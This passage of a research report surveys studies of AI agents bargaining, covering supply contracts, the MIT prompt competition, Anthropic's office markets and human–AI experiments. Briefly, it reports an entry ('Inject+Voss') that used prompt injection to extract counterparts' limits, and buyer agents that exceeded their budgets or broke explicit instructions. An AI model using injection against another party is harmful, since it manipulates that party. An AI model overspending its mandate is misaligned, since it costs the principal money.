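Part of the delay comes from how sellers open. Buyers who made the first offer asked for 77.8 parts on average when demand was strong and 41.6 when it was weak, which largely revealed their demand to the seller. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 parts on average, about halfway between the two cases, although no buyer wants 60. A seller following the theory would instead make an offer that suits only a buyer with strong demand, and use the reply to learn which kind of buyer it faces.

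### Contracts that lose money

Most of the surplus that the agents missed before discounting was lost because they agreed on slightly wrong quantities. Loss-making contracts accounted for only about an eighth of the shortfall, but they are worse for the company that signs one, and they came almost entirely from two models. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a loss-making contract 36.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B's did 20% of the time. Neither model reasons step by step before answering. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash does, and its rate was 2.9%, although it belongs to the same weak group.

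In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer lost money. A seller can check an offer by multiplying the quantity by its unit cost, but a buyer has to estimate its sales. Suppose a buyer with weak demand considers paying 2,300 for 40 parts, which it can sell for 60 each. Because demand sometimes falls short of 40, it should expect to sell only about 36. Those sales would bring in about 2,160, so it would lose about 140 on average. It would make a profit of 100 only if it sold all 40.

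This may also explain why GPT-4o-mini looked safer in TERMS-Bench, the test by Zhang and colleagues in which agents bargained only over price. There it only had to compare one number with its limit, and it never closed a deal when no price could suit both sides. A company can avoid most such losses by having an ordinary program calculate the expected profit before an agent signs. Liang and Xu consider this check essential for weak models, which broke an explicit instruction, and suggest lighter monitoring for the others.

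### Who gets the larger share

In self-play, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The three OpenAI models fell between 38% and 42%, while Alibaba's ranged from 53% to 91%.

These averages are hard to interpret on their own. When Qwen3-Max plays both sides and the buyer gets 91%, the model could be a strong buyer, a weak seller or both. Liang and Xu therefore had the three flagship models negotiate with each other, 240 times for each pairing of buyer and seller. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in these negotiations and in self-play. The figure for a Qwen buyer facing a GPT seller is calculated from averages in the study.

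| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was a strong buyer but a weak seller. It got more from each seller than the other two buyers did, and it kept less against each buyer than the other two sellers did. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in these mixed pairings, where its buyers averaged 67%. But that average includes negotiations with Qwen's weak sellers, whereas Qwen's buyers averaged 60% without facing them. If two models take each role equally often, Gemini gets the larger share, about 56% against GPT and 59% against Qwen. For a company that only buys, the buyers' results alone are the relevant ones.

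The agents' private reasoning suggests some causes. Gemini often opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2's reasoning focused on fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to ask for its cost plus a margin, which leaves the buyer most of the difference between cost and resale value. It is unknown why the companies' models differ in this way, since the study could not vary how they were trained.

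When Liang and Xu removed the messages and allowed only numbers, the three companies stayed in the same order, so persuasive language is not the main reason for that order. Agreement fell slightly, to 96.4%, and the agents captured 92.8% of the surplus, so talk helped them a little. Talk also affected how the surplus was divided for some models. Without messages, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's mid-tier model, rose from 42% to 51%.

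### Why a better model enlarges the surplus more than its share

Liang and Xu estimated how much each feature of the main experiment contributed to the differences in results. The model's capability accounted for 66% of the variation in surplus that they could explain. It accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, while the discount factors accounted for 90%.

Much of this contrast comes from the self-play design, in which the same model plays both buyer and seller. Both sides benefit if either one calculates the right quantity. To claim a larger share, however, an agent needs an advantage over its counterpart, and in self-play neither side has one. A better model improves the buyer and the seller together, so their improvements in bargaining largely cancel out.

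When the two sides used different models from the same company, capability affected how they divided the surplus. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a GPT-5.2 seller kept 62% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini seller kept 48%. The stronger seller held out longer. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5-mini as the buyer raised the buyer's share from 42% to 52% against GPT-5-mini sellers, but by less than three points against GPT-5.2 sellers. Mixing the two models barely changed the size of the surplus.

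So paying for a better model can help a company get a larger share of a deal, as it did in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an office marketplace run by Claude agents. But the Qwen results show that greater general ability does not guarantee a larger share across companies or roles.

The four features in the analysis together explained only 7% of the variation in surplus and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Capability accounted for 66% of that 7%. The company that made the model was not one of the four features. The same agents could also get quite different results from one run to the next.

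### Writing patience into the prompt

The agents responded to the discount factors in their instructions, but much less than the theory predicts. When the buyer had a factor of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, the buyer should have received about 91% of the surplus but received 71%. With the factors reversed, the buyer should have received about 13% but received 40%. Agents of all nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts, although both sides knew exactly how patient the other was. Agents in the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues also failed to use information they had about the counterpart.

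Opening also gave little advantage. Buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they did not.

A company can give its agent a discount factor that differs from its own. A person's impatience in bargaining reflects what waiting really costs them, but an agent bears no such cost, so its principal sets its patience in the prompt. Liang and Xu tested prompts with discount factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 while keeping the counterpart's at 0.9, then recalculated each result using the principal's true cost of delay.

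For sellers, the best instruction was usually to be patient. When the principal's true factor was 0.9, stating it truthfully gave the best average result for all nine models. When it was 0.7, seven of the nine did better with a prompt that said 0.9.

Buyers showed no such simple pattern. With a true factor of 0.9, four models did best when the prompt gave that number and five when it gave a lower one. GPT-5-mini earned 234 more on average when its prompt gave 0.7, a large gain given that the average surplus was about 1,560. A lower number may have helped by shortening the talks, since buyers who hold out can lose more from the delay than they gain. Talks averaged 3.09 rounds when the buyer's factor was 0.7, compared with 3.39 when both sides had 0.9.

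Choosing the best prompt separately for each model and situation gained buyers about 75 on average and sellers about 18. Liang and Xu picked the best of three prompts after seeing the results, so a company should expect to gain less in new negotiations. Both agents also knew each other's discount factors in the experiment. Liang and Xu did not test the conditions a real supplier would face, where it could not see the buyer's prompt and would have to infer the buyer's patience from its offers.

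Without discount factors, the agents captured as much surplus as before but took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39. Companies that don't tell their agents in the prompt that delay reduces a deal's value may therefore want to limit the number of rounds.

### One model, hundreds of prompts

Liang and Xu kept the instructions nearly the same and changed the model. In the MIT negotiation competition from the first section, entrants wrote their own instructions, but the same small OpenAI model followed all of them. The paper on the competition, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026, covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt authors, more than the early draft did.

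Entrants first practised with an agent selling a used lamp, then tried their prompts in a negotiation they had not seen before. They then revised the prompts and submitted them to a round robin, in which each agent negotiated with every other agent. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes three kinds of negotiation. One was the sale of a chair, where only the price mattered. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, had several issues, so the agents could create value by trading concessions. The organisers scored each agent on speed, value and the impression it left on its counterpart.

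To find out what kind of prompt did well, Vaccaro and colleagues then had another language model rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers checked a sample of the ratings.

Warm agents reached deals more often in all three settings and left a better impression. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more value with their counterparts. But in talks that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and created no more value. Dominant agents earned more points in the deals they made, but the two sides together created less value.

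These results fit together because an agent earns nothing from a failed negotiation. Suppose a cold agent gets 60 points per deal but reaches a deal in only six of ten negotiations, while a warm agent gets 45 points per deal and reaches one in nine of ten. The cold agent averages 36 points per negotiation and the warm agent 40.5. Comparing only completed deals may also overstate how well cold agents negotiate. If only the most accommodating counterparts were willing to deal with them, the deals they closed were the easier ones.

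The agent in the entry "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), so it claimed little value overall. The agent in "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use everything it had learned from listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It closed deals and also claimed a good share of the value.

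AI agents may leave a negotiation when their counterpart is rude because language models learn from human writing, in which people often walk away from bullies. Warm agents in the competition thanked their counterparts more often and phrased proposals more tentatively, which makes it easier for the other side to continue.

Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less if one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even when treated badly. In the supply contract, a buyer can't realistically leave without a rival quote that is at most slightly above the supplier's price.

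### How the winner prepared

The overall winner, NegoMate, had its agent write out a preparation before every negotiation. This is known as chain-of-thought prompting, because the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The preparation had five parts:

- its role and its main and secondary goals
- how much each issue mattered to those goals
- an acceptable price range and the point at which to walk away
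- what the counterpart probably wanted, and what each side knew that the other did not
- several possible strategies, compared in a table before choosing one

The prompt also included safeguards to keep the counterpart from extracting this analysis. Almost all of the steps on the list would be familiar from a business-school negotiation course. People often skip some of them when short of time, but an agent can do them before every negotiation. NegoMate did well on creating value, claiming value and making a good impression on counterparts. Another entry, "Inject+Voss", claimed a great deal of value by using prompt injection to extract its counterparts' limits, but they rated it very badly.

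It is less certain that either warmth or preparation caused the success, because the researchers did not assign them at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose experiments that directly vary an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps. They also warn that the effects may differ between models.

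That warning applies to the competition itself, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that signed the most loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study. Preparing in writing probably helps such a model more than it helps one that already reasons before answering. Warmth may also be less useful to stronger models. Its advantage came from avoiding failed talks, and Liang and Xu's flagship models reached a deal every time without being told to be warm. If stronger models always agree anyway, warmth can't prevent any failures and may only lower their scores. But those models never faced a counterpart told to be ruthless, and they might walk away from one.

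The wording of the instructions will probably still matter as models improve. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended on who had written the instructions. If a company gives all its buyers the same model, some will probably still get better deals than others.

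### No second meeting

Each negotiation in Liang and Xu's study and the MIT competition started afresh, and the agents faced no later consequences from their deals. A Qwen buyer that took 91% of the surplus never had to ask the same seller for priority in a shortage. A seller that keeps only 9% has little to lose by breaking an informal promise, so the buyer's best result in a single negotiation could be a poor one for a contract that is renegotiated every year.

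In the MIT competition, warmth helped within a single conversation by keeping the other agent from leaving. Vaccaro and colleagues compare this result with the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The parallel is loose, because Axelrod's programs played many rounds against the same opponent and could reward cooperation and punish defection.

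We don't know whether it would help again at the next meeting. People who felt better about one negotiation did better in the next, as the first section described, but an agent's good impression of its counterpart is lost unless the scaffold stores it. Vaccaro and Curhan list this among the open questions. They suggest that warm agents might earn little at first and more as trust grows, while dominant agents might do well early and then lose ground as their counterparts become resentful. To find out, researchers would have to give agents a record of their earlier deals and let them choose whether to deal with the same counterpart again.

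## What happens when agents bargain for real people in a market?

The agents in the MIT competition had a written goal and one assigned counterpart at a time. In a market, an agent selling someone's old bicycle has to find out what the bicycle is worth to its owner, look for a buyer, and decide whether to take an offer or wait for a better one. Anthropic tested whether language models could do all of this in *Project Deal*, an office marketplace that ran in December 2025, and published the results in April 2026.

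### An office market run by Claude

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a separate prompt for each person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where the software gave them turns at random. They could post items, make offers and close deals, but could not first check with the people they represented. Afterwards, the employees met to exchange the goods.

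In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, items and interviews. In two of the markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned about the difference in models, and which market was real, only after completing a survey.

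### The same bicycle with two different models

Anthropic ran the market several times, which let it compare prices for the same item when different models were selling it. Average prices alone would not show which model bargains better, because the Opus agents might happen to represent people with more valuable things. One broken folding bicycle, with the same seller and the same buyer, sold for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

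Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of $20.05 and the median of $12.

Anthropic compared how many deals the same person made with each model in the two mixed markets. People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus. That is a large difference, since the average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4 deals, but more deals are not necessarily better. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, or roughly half an extra sale per person, and even that difference may be chance. Most of the extra deals were therefore probably purchases, and an agent can easily buy things its principal doesn't need, as when one participant's agent bought him the exact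 snowboard he already owned.

The price comparison also has a weakness, because the experiment randomized who got which model but not which deals took place. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 comes from better searching rather than better bargaining. For example, when Opus was selling a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. The ruby's owner benefits from the extra $30 either way, but a company that always deals with the same supplier would gain nothing from better searching.

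The participants were all volunteers from Anthropic, which also made both models, and they traded cheap goods. One of them asked for an agent that would not haggle, because he wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice. But the market lasted only a week, and Anthropic did not report whether anyone later lost goodwill by bargaining hard.

### A disadvantage that people did not notice

In the survey, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated deals for fairness, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. These averages are a weak test because deals unfair to the buyer can cancel out deals unfair to the seller. Participants also rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

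Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, these numbers are consistent with either no preference or a fairly strong preference for Opus.

Even so, the participants could see four versions of their own results. An ordinary customer whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 sees only that result and has no way of knowing that another agent would have sold it for $65.

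### What an agent learns in five minutes

The duplicate snowboard suggests that an agent can guess a person's taste right and still not know what the person needs. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) studied how well agents learn people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, then their agents traded with each other on an open floor. Each participant also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well the agent understood that person's preferences.

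The agents' rankings of the ten books agreed with the participants' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents were still wrong about which of two books a participant preferred about four times in ten.

The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented. Suppose a participant loves thrillers, but the only book she mentions in the chat is a history of Rome. Her agent might swap her thriller for another history book and treat the trade as a success. A more skilful negotiator with the same information would make the same mistake.

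A longer interview or letting the agent ask before it closes a deal would help, but both take up the principal's time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describe this as the basic tradeoff users face between the quality of their decisions and the effort they save. A five-minute interview may be enough for a used book, but few people would let an agent accept a job for them after one that short.

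### Choosing whom to bargain with

In a larger market, an agent also has to work out which sellers to contact. A second quote helps it bargain by giving it an outside option. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulates a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. The customers are fictional, and each has a list of requirements, such as empanadas and free parking. A customer is satisfied only if the business meets all of them.

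The customer's agent writes a search query, reads pages of results, sends questions to some of the businesses, receives proposals and pays for one. Microsoft scores a market by adding up what the purchases were worth to the customers and subtracting the prices they paid.

When the agents received the three best matches at the start, several models from 2025 came close to the highest possible score. In another test, Microsoft varied how many results a search could return, from 3 to 100. Every model did worse with more results:

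| Model | Score with 3 results | Score with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted over a hundred businesses, but its score still fell. Microsoft suspects that the models have trouble handling so much text at once.

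The agents also rarely compared proposals. GPT-4o accepted the first one it received every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 87% of the time. In the supply contract, such an agent would sign with the first supplier to answer, and the buyer would never get the rival quote of 100 that limits what it should pay. Businesses would then have more reason to answer quickly than to offer good terms. A principal could require the agent to collect three proposals before accepting one, but an agent that reads long lists badly may also compare proposals badly.

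### Mismatched agents and broken budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after an agent has found a seller. They had nine models bargain with each other in one-off negotiations over the price of 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and houses). The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost, so in some cases the right result was no deal.

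To measure the cost of having the weaker agent, researchers first had the model DeepSeek-R1 play both buyer and seller, then replaced one side with a weaker model. They compared the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing of models. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less.

One reason for this imbalance is that a weak buyer could pay only a little more. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the price was only about 6% below retail. A weak seller could let the price fall much further, to its own cost or below. In *Project Deal*, where there was no retail price, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount by using the weaker model.

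The 14% is a drop in the price the seller received, although the paper describes it as lost profit. Profit falls by a larger percentage because the seller's costs stay the same. If a product costs the seller 70 and normally sells for 94, a 14% lower price reduces the profit from 24 to about 11.

Some buyer agents also exceeded their budgets. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, in 2.7%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone with a retail price of $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900.

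An ordinary program can block a purchase that exceeds the budget, but it won't make the agent bargain harder for a price within the budget. Agents with more money tended to accept any price they could afford. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often because the seller had asked about their budget and they had revealed it. A principal can avoid part of this problem by telling the agent what the product is worth to them rather than how much money is in the account.

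Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI in June 2025 that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase. Newer models probably exceed budgets less often, but having a weaker model than the other side remains a disadvantage. Haiku 4.5 is newer than any model in this study, and it still lost money to Opus.

### The same model with different people behind it

Two people who use the same model can also get different results because they instruct it differently. In *Agentic Interactions*, each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had a $4,000 surplus to divide. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they wanted.

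Each person's bonus was the average of what their two agents gained, divided by 1,000. Someone whose buying agent gained $2,500 and whose selling agent gained $1,500 received $2. This gave everyone the same goal, so differences in taste could not explain differences in results.

Language models are partly random, so even identical instructions would have produced somewhat different results. But participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in results, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%, but some of that may reflect chance, because a summary containing many numbers can match random variation.

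Some of these patterns were reversed among people who negotiated over the same car themselves. Someone who negotiates badly in person may therefore do well through an agent, and vice versa. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and consider it a new source of inequality.

### Why instructions mattered in some studies and not in others

In *Project Deal*, people who asked for an aggressive agent did not sell significantly more often or at significantly higher prices, nor did they buy more cheaply. Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and it reached a similar conclusion after re-running every trading floor of *Project Swap* dozens of times. In *Agentic Interactions*, by contrast, better models made little difference. Anthropic acknowledges this tension. Much of it comes from differences in what each study varied.

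| Study | What differed in the instructions | Models | Effect of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Project Deal* | Whether a person asked for aggressive bargaining | Opus or Haiku, assigned at random | None that was statistically significant |
| Anthropic's *Project Swap* | Instructions that Anthropic changed in re-runs | Several | Smaller than the effect of the model |
| MIT competition (Vaccaro and colleagues) | The whole prompt | The same for everyone | Large |
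| *Agentic Interactions* | The whole prompt | Better models changed little | Large |
| Liang and Xu | The discount factor | Nine | Large for the division of the surplus, small for its size |

The MIT competition could not show whether the choice of model matters, because every entrant used the same one. Its entrants also wrote their own prompts. In *Project Deal*, people only answered questions and Anthropic then wrote the prompts, which removed much of the difference between people who instruct an agent well and people who don't.

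The result in *Project Deal* also concerns only the manner of bargaining, so it does not show that a seller's instructions made no difference. Goods from people who wanted an aggressive seller sold for about $6 more. Anthropic does not count this as an effect of the instructions, because these people had also named asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the $6. But an asking price is an instruction too. Some of these people probably owned more valuable things, so the $6 is probably not all due to what they told the agent.

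The discount factors in Liang and Xu's study also changed the numbers an agent worked with, and they strongly affected who got the larger share. Together, these results suggest that the limits, targets and costs in a mandate matter more than its tone.

The MIT competition is the main evidence against this, since warmth is a matter of tone. But warmth helped there mostly by preventing failed talks, which do less harm in an office market, where an agent can try someone else.

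*Project Deal* was also too small to rule out that aggressive instructions help. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, but given the uncertainty it reports, the true effect could be anything from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. The evidence on models is stronger than the evidence on instructions because Anthropic assigned the models at random, whereas people chose their agent's manner themselves.

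### Will agents widen inequality or give more people a negotiator?

Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers whose phones run a small model while large merchants use a powerful one in the cloud. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality.

The prices in *Project Deal* support this worry. They also suggest that paying for a better agent is partly an arms race. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the $2.68 that sellers gain and the $2.45 that buyers save would almost cancel out, and the average price would rise by only 23 cents. People would still have a reason to pay for Opus, because anyone who didn't would lose money to those who did.

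However, most people have never had anyone to negotiate for them. Even a mediocre agent may help someone who would otherwise pay a bill without questioning it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that already do some of this work, such as Pine AI, which disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. Liang and Xu point out that automation similarly lets companies negotiate with suppliers too small to be worth a manager's time.

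The first argument compares a weak agent with a strong one, and the second compares it with no agent at all. A weak agent can be worse than a strong one and still be better than none. For example, a person who loses $2.50 on a $20 item but saves half an hour of messages may be happy with the exchange. *Project Deal* did not include a market in which people haggled for themselves, so we can't tell from it whether Haiku's users would have been better off without an agent.

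The effect depends largely on whether prices are already negotiable. A fixed price protects people who are bad at bargaining, because everyone pays the same. If agents turn fixed prices into negotiable ones, people with weak agents could pay more than they do now. Phone bills and repair quotes are often negotiable already, so a cheap agent would mostly help people who never ask for a lower price.

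Giving everyone the same model would not remove the differences in machine fluency that *Agentic Interactions* found. Interviewing people, as Anthropic did, may reduce the effect of those differences because nobody has to know how to write a good prompt. None of these studies directly compared interviews with prompts that people wrote themselves.

A cheap agent may also serve someone other than its user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose goals an agent may pursue alongside its user's. A free shopping agent that earns commissions could steer people towards certain merchants, and they would probably find this even harder to notice than a weak model.

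People can't switch away from a bad agent if they don't know it is bad. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites the result from *Project Deal* as a reason to measure objectively how well an agent serves its user. Anthropic found the gap between its models only because it ran the same market several times. A company that sells negotiating agents could similarly rerun a sample of its customers' negotiations in simulation with a stronger model and publish how much the customers lost.

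Some alternatives to bargaining leave less room for a strong negotiator to take advantage of a weak one. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among agents, although each agent would still have to know what its principal wants. A group that shares something could also use a single agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users who had to share things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. But these users mostly needed to coordinate, whereas the buyer and seller of a bicycle want different prices and may not trust the same agent to set the price.

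## How do people fare against an AI negotiator, and with one on their side?

Whether an agent helps someone depends partly on how well people bargain by themselves. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues compared language models with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. They collected 167 sessions with students and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents, all based on business school teaching cases.

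### Business students and models on the same case

Each side in a PieArena case has an outside option and a private formula that turns a contract into a payoff. The pair's score for value creation is the deal's surplus divided by the largest surplus any contract could produce. Each side's share of the surplus shows how much value it claimed. In the supply contract, splitting payment and volume down the middle earned 40 of 60 possible points, so the pair would score 67% for value creation and each side would have claimed half.

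In the job-offer case, a firm hires a consultant for a few months, and the two sides negotiate the start date, division, city, salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. The consultant has debts, so up to a limit a signing bonus is worth more to her than the same amount of salary, and it costs the firm little or nothing extra. Pairs that negotiate only salary miss this gain.

Twenty-three pairs of students captured 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. Each of 13 models then played both sides 20 times, with and without a scaffold. Here are six of them:

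| Model on both sides | Surplus captured without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did better than the students by more than chance would explain. Several others did worse, including the last three in the table. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students.

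The scaffold requires a model to write down both sides' aims and a goal for each round, which makes it look for trades such as a larger bonus for a lower salary. The strongest models apparently find such trades without being told to look, and GPT-5 had only four points left to gain. In cases with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80% of its calculations right without the scaffold but 57% with it, possibly because the extra text gave it more to keep track of.

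A model that creates little value when negotiating with a copy of itself can still be a tough opponent. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was among the leading models when different models competed for shares of the surplus in multi-issue cases.

Students also negotiated against GPT-5 directly. In one case, they were selling a small apartment property and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, and the scaffold made no significant difference. But the students were always the sellers, and no students played this case against each other, so part of GPT-5's advantage may come from being the buyer.

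The other case was a job offer with seven issues, which students negotiated as their final assignment. They had just received extra teaching on trading concessions across issues, and they played both roles. This time the students took 53.8% and GPT-5, with its scaffold, took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In both cases, more than nine in ten sessions ended in a deal.

So a company whose buyers have this much training would not obviously get better deals by replacing them with GPT-5 in a complex negotiation. But most people have never taken such a course, and stronger models have appeared since. All the students came from one business school, and each negotiation was a single encounter.

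### The same total from different bargaining

A pair's total may reveal little about how the two sides reached it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns offering some chips of one colour for some of another, three times each. If both of the other players accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. People kept their gains as a bonus.

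The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to groups of "Bayesian agents", programs written for this game. No person played against a machine. With three colours, people captured 59% of the possible surplus and the better language model captured 62%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80%.

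People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, which looks fair even though equal numbers of chips can differ in value. Suppose two players both value a green chip at 50 cents, but the first values a blue chip at 60 cents and the second values it at 90. If the first player gave one blue chip for one green, she would lose 10 cents, so she should refuse. If she gave two blue chips for three green, each player would gain 30 cents.

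GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, up to five for one, and some of its proposals would have left it worse off. Other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. These concessions hardly show in the group's total, because the chips go to another member of the group. If GPT-4o played against a tough negotiator, the same habit would transfer money from the person it represented to the other side. Giving chips away early also left the models without the chips they needed for better trades later.

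The Bayesian agents bargained in the opposite way. Each starts by treating all possible private values of the other players as equally likely. It then picks the proposal with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the chance that someone accepts. Suppose one proposal would earn $1 with an 80% chance of acceptance, and another would earn $2.50 with a 40% chance. The first is worth 80 cents on average and the second $1, so the agent makes the second, even though the others will probably refuse it.

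A refusal uses up one of the agent's three turns but also gives it information. If nobody will give six red chips for four green ones, the agent can rule out every combination of values at which someone would have gained from that trade, which helps it make a better proposal next.

This works well among programs that accept any trade that leaves them better off. But people take offence at greedy offers, and a supplier who has refused several may stop answering. Qian and colleagues warn that such refusals could do harm in repeated dealings, and they don't expect the programs' success to carry over to real negotiations. The language models in their study date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

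### How people treat an AI counterpart

If people bargain differently with a machine, the result an agent gets for its principal depends on more than the agent's skill. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested whether they do in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, an experiment at the University of Osaka with 78 people, most of them students. In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a last offer. Each further offer multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

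Purely selfish players would settle at once, and the second player would get only 16 points. In the last stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which are worth 60 one stage earlier. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in the middle stage and could keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 at the start (40 × 0.4), so the first player needs to offer only 16.

A third of the participants played against other people, and a third against GPT-5.4. The rest also played against GPT-5.4, but the points it earned could count toward another participant's pay.

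| | Human opponent | AI | AI whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer that people made | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People who accepted an opening offer below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI slightly less than they offered each other, though far more than 16. Overall, they refused unequal offers from the AI about as often as those from people, but in the last five rounds they were more willing to accept an unequal offer from the AI than from a person. This conflicts with an earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), which Fu and colleagues summarise, where people refused bad offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

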